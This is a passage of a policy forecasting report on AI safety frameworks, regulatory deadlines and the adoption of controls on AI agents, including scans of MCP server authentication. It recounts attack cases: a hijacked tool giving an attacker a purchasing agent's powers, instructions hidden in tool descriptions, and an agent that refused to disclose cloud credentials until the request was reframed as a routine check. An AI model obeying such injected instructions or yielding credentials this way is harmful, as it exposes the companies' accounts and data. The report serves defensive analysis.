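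An estimated 14 of the twenty Seoul signatories will have published a framework, by METR's definition, by 31 December 2027. Eight were missing in December 2025, and no new company had published one since March, which amounts to 72 company-months without a publication. Mistral and Z.ai went another six months each, bringing the total to 84. Assuming one publication is due about now, the rate is one per 84 company-months, which gives each missing company roughly a 25% chance of publishing in the 24 months to the end of 2027. That would add about two companies to the twelve that had already published.

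The new laws should raise this number only slightly, because SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and most of the missing companies are probably below that. An 80% range is 12 to 16. This is wider than the calculation alone would give, because the calculation treats the companies as independent, and one EU enforcement case could persuade several at once.

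Will any company receive an overall grade of B or higher in an AI Safety Index published by the end of 2027? Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one rose by a single step, four fell and three stayed the same. From this record, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that a company's grade rises from one edition to the next. Anthropic would need to rise two steps, probably with three editions to go. The chance of at least two rises in three editions is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%.

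Anthropic is 0.04 points below a B-, which makes the first step easier, but grades have fallen more often than they have risen. The estimate stays at 10%, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%.

| Question | From past cases | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU postpones its high-risk rules again | 29% | 35% |
| Seoul signatories with a framework, out of 20 | 14 | 14 (12 to 16) |
| Any company graded B or higher | 10% | 10% |

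### Does it help that there are so few developers?

The best argument that past cases are too pessimistic is that one of the main causes of delay was the number of separate organisations that had to act. The chip-card switch involved 4.6 million storefronts, whereas SB 53's strictest duties probably apply to about ten companies. These companies employ many of the world's best software engineers, do not have to install equipment in shops, and run their main models on servers they control or rent. A new safeguard can therefore reach every user at once, much as post-quantum key exchange did when a default was changed.

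Governments can also act quickly against a single company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, days after its release. No authority in the earlier cases could have stopped a million websites that fast. This argument is weaker for developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek that let anyone download their models, because a developer cannot change copies other people already hold.

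The best argument for the reverse is that every earlier mandate required something that already worked. Website owners who left SHA-1 could install a SHA-2 certificate, and Year 2000 programmers knew what a correct date looked like. Nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a very capable model will not try to escape its test environment. OpenAI's defence that every major lab has the same problem supports this. A deadline is much less able to produce a new remedy than to make companies install a known one.

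Because there are few AI developers, each one also has more influence over the rules. If one of ten refuses, a tenth of the industry has not complied, and the authority may prefer to change the requirement. Developers also write their own safety frameworks, whereas the shops and government agencies in the earlier cases could not write the security standards they had to meet.

The first argument is stronger for rules that require publication, and the second for rules that require a model to meet a level of safety. The four deadlines for publishing or documenting (Seoul, SB 53, and the start and enforcement of the EU's duties for general-purpose models) all held. From these four, Laplace's rule gives a 17% chance that an authority will postpone the next such deadline by a year or more, compared with 47% from all the earlier cases. For a rule that requires a level of safety, 47% is probably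 too low until there is an agreed way to measure that level.

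## How soon would companies adopt required controls on AI agents?

If the main agent platforms turned basic controls on by default, about 65% of companies' agents would probably have them two years later. With official advice alone, the figure would be about 30%. Both are rough estimates, because nearly everything governments have published on the subject is advice, and the only control outsiders have measured is whether the servers that connect agents to tools check who is calling. A scan published in May 2026 found that 41% of these servers did not.

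### What an agent is, and five ways to limit it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent can open the invoice, look up the supplier and pay it. US officials use a similar definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (Since a presidential order of September 2026, US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", so the title refers to ordinary AI systems.)

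Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries explain the risks of AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one hypothetical example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

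The guidance recommends five ordinary controls, among many others, that would make this attack harder:

- **Its own identity.** Each agent has its own cryptographic keys, so the company can tell its actions from those of staff and other agents, and can cut off one agent without affecting the rest.
- **Least privilege.** An agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The purchasing agent might read contracts but not edit them.
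- **Activity logs.** The company records what the agent does, in a place where the agent cannot alter the record.
- **Human approval.** A person confirms any action that is costly or hard to reverse. The people who design or run the system decide which actions these are, not the agent.
- **A way to stop it.** Staff can interrupt a task midway and undo what the agent has done.

Companies have long used most of these controls for their employees. The agencies warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents, which can act faster than anyone can monitor.

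### Who is asking, and with what force

The six agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It is not binding, and it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Following that advice would rule out many of the uses companies want agents for.

Later advice is similar. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency called in August for human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. These include shutting down unwanted activity and checking that containment works before restarting an agent.

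NIST is also preparing standards for AI agents. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported that NIST launched the initiative on 17 February and asked for comments on agents' security by 9 March and on their identity and permissions by 2 April. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also invited finance, health care and education organisations to sessions where they could describe their difficulties with agents. The sessions were meant to inform future standards and did not set rules for the three industries.

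NIST's work on control overlays is the most likely route to a binding US rule. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of security controls adapted to a particular use. NIST takes these controls from a catalogue that federal agencies already have to follow. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists two planned overlays for agents, one for single agents and one for groups. NIST proposed the project in August 2025, but 14 months later the page had only an outline for predictive AI and no draft for agents.

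Some existing laws require parts of the list, though not specifically for agents. US health-privacy rules require hospitals to give each user of electronic patient records a unique identifier and to record activity in those systems. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs and let a person stop them, but only from December 2027. Insurers and large customers could also demand the controls by contract, as the card networks did with shops. Such contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't easily count them.

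### How many servers check who is calling?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the common way to connect AI models to tools. A company can, for example, put an MCP server in front of its customer database so that agents can use it. The agent gets a list of tools from the server and calls the one it needs. The server often holds the database password, so if it accepts connections from anyone, strangers can read the database.

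The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authentication, meaning no way to check a caller's identity. In March 2025 the protocol gained rules based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The specification makes authorization "OPTIONAL", although *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) states that it requires OAuth on all hosted servers. A server that restricts access over the web should use the OAuth rules, but it does not have to restrict access.

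*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest scan that reports authentication. It found 28,715 candidates through search engines for internet-connected machines and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers. Roughly 14 months after the OAuth rules appeared, about 59% of these servers checked callers in some way, with 30% using OAuth and 29% using a fixed key or token. The other 41% had no authentication.

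Security companies have published less favourable figures. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports the earliest scan, by the company Knostic. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* covers publicly reachable servers in cloud systems.

| Scan | Where the servers came from | Servers checked | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | search engine for connected machines | 119 of 1,862 | 100% |
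| Sohail | two public directories | 76 | 9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | search engines for connected machines | 7,973 | 41% |
| Wiz | cloud systems | not stated | 70% list their tools, 42% return data |

These scans don't show how quickly authentication spread. An early search for servers that describe themselves to strangers would tend to miss the protected ones, so the drop from Goldberg's 100% to the later 41% may overstate progress. Sohail's 9% is low mainly because most of the servers in that sample run on a single platform that requires a login. Two of Wiz's figures differ by 28 percentage points because a server can safely show its list of tools to strangers if it rejects their attempts to use them.

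Not every open server is dangerous. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, and Wiz put the share of exposed servers that led to a sensitive system at about 10%. But in one of the serious cases, a server meant for internal use gave strangers access to over 5,000 customer records, with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The number of servers is also uncertain. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 eight days later. Censys began scanning only on 24 April, so most of that increase probably reflects better coverage. In the first count, 687 servers offered functions for controlling the machine itself, such as running commands. Censys did not try these functions, and at least one alarming server was probably a decoy for attackers.

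### The effect of a platform's default

Sohail's small study provides the best evidence on defaults. Smithery, which hosts MCP servers for others, puts a login in front of every one. Of the 56 Smithery servers that Sohail could reach, 53 required authentication and the other three failed to connect properly. Of 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required it, seven were open and three failed.

Leaving out the failures, all of Smithery's servers were protected, compared with 59% of the others. Zhou and colleagues found a matching share across the internet, but the match may be luck because the 59% comes from only 17 servers. Developers who chose Smithery may already have been more careful, so the comparison does not prove that the default caused the difference. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanning software, so the date is uncertain.

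Requiring a login also makes other checks harder. Attackers can hide instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads and may obey. Scanners can look for such instructions only if they can see the server's tools, and 83% of the servers in Sohail's sample required a login first. DHS could check federal email settings from outside, but a regulator of agents would often need its own login or an auditor inside the company.

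Outsiders can see almost nothing of the permissions, logs, human approval and stopping mechanisms that companies use to control AI agents, so adoption is hard to measure. Wiz says that many companies do not record the instructions their agents receive, but gives no figure. Surveys help only partly, because companies tend to overrate themselves and firms that sell agent security benefit from alarming results. The federal order on event logging, which 20 of 23 agencies failed to meet on time, may be a closer guide to how soon companies would adopt these controls.

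### Three forecasts

The forecasts cover AI agents that can change data, spend money or send messages in a company's live systems. They estimate what share of these agents an independent auditor, checking a random sample, would find to have their own identity, limited permissions and an activity log. The forecast period starts when platforms change their defaults or when a regulator announces a rule. If companies receive only advice, it starts now.

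Nobody has done such an audit, so the starting share is a guess. The forecasts start at 20%, lower than the 30% of MCP servers that use OAuth, because an agent must have all three controls to count.

**Platforms make the controls the default.** The closest precedent is post-quantum key exchange in browsers, whose share of connections to Cloudflare grew at a logistic rate (k) of about 1.5 per year from early 2024 to December 2026. TLS 1.3, which also spread through defaults, grew at only 0.4 among popular sites. A rate of 1, near the middle of those two, takes the share of companies using the controls from 20% to 40% after one year, 65% after two and 97% after five. The 97% figure is too high, because some companies will build their own agents or turn the controls off. They have more reason to do so than browser users, who never noticed the new key exchange, because a permission limit can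 stop an agent from finishing its work. The five-year estimate is therefore 85%.

**If a regulator requires the controls and audits them**, past cases suggest that about 60% of companies would meet a two-year deadline. The closest case is the federal email order, which between 57% and 74% of domains met after a year. Across the earlier cases, the median share at the first deadline was about 50%. The estimate here is higher because companies can add these controls in software without waiting for many others, though auditors cannot check them from outside as DHS checked email. The one-year estimate is only 30% because many companies would act late. The five-year estimate of 85% allows for a postponement, which past cases suggest has a 47% chance.

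**If only guidance exists**, the closest case is the adoption of DMARC, which protects against forged email, among the million most popular domains. Without a general mandate, it grew at a k of about 0.6 per year. Government publications had no visible effect on whether software developers signed their packages. A k of 0.3, halfway between these two cases, gives 25% adoption after one year, 31% after two and 53% after five.

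The table gives the resulting estimates, which are original to these forecasts, with 80% ranges in brackets. The ranges are judgements and are wide partly because the starting share is unknown.

| Situation | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms make the controls the default | 40% (25–60%) | 65% (40–85%) | 85% (65–95%) |
| A regulator requires and audits them | 30% (15–55%) | 60% (35–85%) | 85% (60–95%) |
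| Only guidance exists | 25% (10–40%) | 30% (10–50%) | 50% (15–75%) |

The regulator's row includes only agents at companies the rule covers. If a rule covered a third of all agents and the rest had only guidance, the overall share after two years would be about 40% (a third of 60% plus two-thirds of 30%).

Counting only agents that have all five controls would give much lower adoption figures, as counting only full compliance did for the 2017 federal directive. If each control were present on 90% of agents, independently of the others, 59% of agents would have all five (0.9^5).

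Repeating Zhou and colleagues' MCP scan in May 2027 with the same method would test the forecast for guidance. A k of 0.3 implies that about 66% of servers would require authentication, up from 59%, with a plausible range of 50% to 80%. A result above 80% would suggest that platforms' defaults were already causing much of the adoption. A result below 59% would mean that owners were adding open servers faster than they were protecting old ones.

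### Agents change faster than payment terminals

Shops kept card terminals for years, but companies are still building most of the agents they will use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download the software development kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. Downloads don't count servers, but if the number of MCP servers grew at the same rate, at least three quarters of them would be new this year.

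Of 100 servers today, 41 are open. A year later there would be 400. If all 300 new ones required a login, the open share would fall to about 10%, even if nobody fixed an old server. If the new ones were like the old, it would stay at 41%. The result would depend mostly on new servers' default settings, which is why the first-year estimate is highest for defaults.

Owners may not update the software they already run, even when new versions come out quickly. Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers it examined used the original 2024 version of MCP, while Censys found that 89% of servers used the March 2025 version. The results may differ because, as in Helme's TLS crawls, the version recorded depends on which versions the scanner offers. A server can also run the newest version with no authentication.

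Some updates could reach many companies at once. Censys found that 43% of servers offered exactly the same tools as at least one other server, which suggests that many owners install the same product. A supplier's fix could protect every copy of its product whose owner installs the fix. The 48% of servers with a set of tools found nowhere else were probably custom-built.

### Who could refuse an uncontrolled agent?

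Anyone can download some capable AI models and run them with their own software. Agents built this way don't run through a platform, so a change to a platform's defaults would never affect them. Mail servers that still accept TLS 1.0 are in a similar position, because browser makers never threatened to reject them.

The services that agents connect to could still act as gatekeepers. An agent can't do much without reaching a bank, an email service or a company database, and those services could refuse any agent that lacked a recognised identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a version of this within companies, which would keep a register of approved agents and deny access to any not on it.

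The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has also begun to support central control. An extension that its maintainers declared stable in 2026 lets a company manage staff access to MCP servers through its existing sign-on system, so one administrator can make a decision that each employee used to make separately. Companies still have to choose to use the extension, and their services have to support it.

This kind of refusal works best for identity controls. A bank can check an agent's credentials, but it can't see whether the agent's owner keeps logs or would notice a fault in time to stop it.

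### A control can be present and not work

Companies can adopt a required control and still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one security flaw in every one, 325 in total. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 were not typical, because the researchers could not test 316 others behind strict company access controls. Even so, a scan that only checked whether a login existed would have passed all 119. Similarly, some Java packages had signatures that were not valid.

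The 29% of MCP servers that rely on fixed keys also count as protected, although attackers can steal keys that companies share among several agents or never change. Counting only OAuth would reduce the protected share from 59% to 30%.

Wiz describes a control that failed because it depended on the model's judgement. Its researchers asked an exposed agent for the credentials of its cloud account, and the agent refused. When they described the same action as a routine permissions check, the agent handed the credentials over. A limit on what the account could reach would have worked however the researchers phrased the request.

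Someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless agent actions a day may stop reading them, but the company's records will still show that a person approved each one. Even complete logs may not reveal an attack, because a request that an attacker makes through an open MCP server looks almost the same as a legitimate one.

An auditor would therefore have to try to defeat a control as well as confirm that it exists. DHS came closer to this in its assessments of the government's most valuable systems than in its email scans, but it fell far behind schedule on those assessments. Testing that thorough would cover few companies a year, so the estimates in the table are for controls that are present, and the share that works would be lower.

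### The requirement may change before companies meet it

SHA-2 was still an acceptable replacement for SHA-1 when the last websites adopted it. Rules for AI agents may become outdated sooner. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, has had five versions in under 21 months, whereas TLS, which encrypts web traffic, had four in nineteen years.

MCP's registration rules show how quickly security advice can become outdated. Before a program can use OAuth, the service has to be able to identify it. The March 2025 version of MCP recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown program register itself automatically. The November 2025 version gave priority to a different method and kept this one mainly for compatibility, and the current draft marks it as deprecated. Dynamic registration was in use on 46% of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues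 found, and 97% of the ones they tested had flaws in how it worked.

If a regulator had made the March 2025 recommendation compulsory and allowed two years, companies would now be working towards a March 2027 deadline for a method that MCP has already deprecated. MCP's maintainers have since adopted a formal policy for withdrawing old features and promised a more predictable release cycle, which should give companies more warning. A regulator could also avoid the problem by requiring a result, such as preventing strangers from using a company's tools, and letting each company choose its method. But companies would then face the same uncertainty that held up Europe's high-risk rules.
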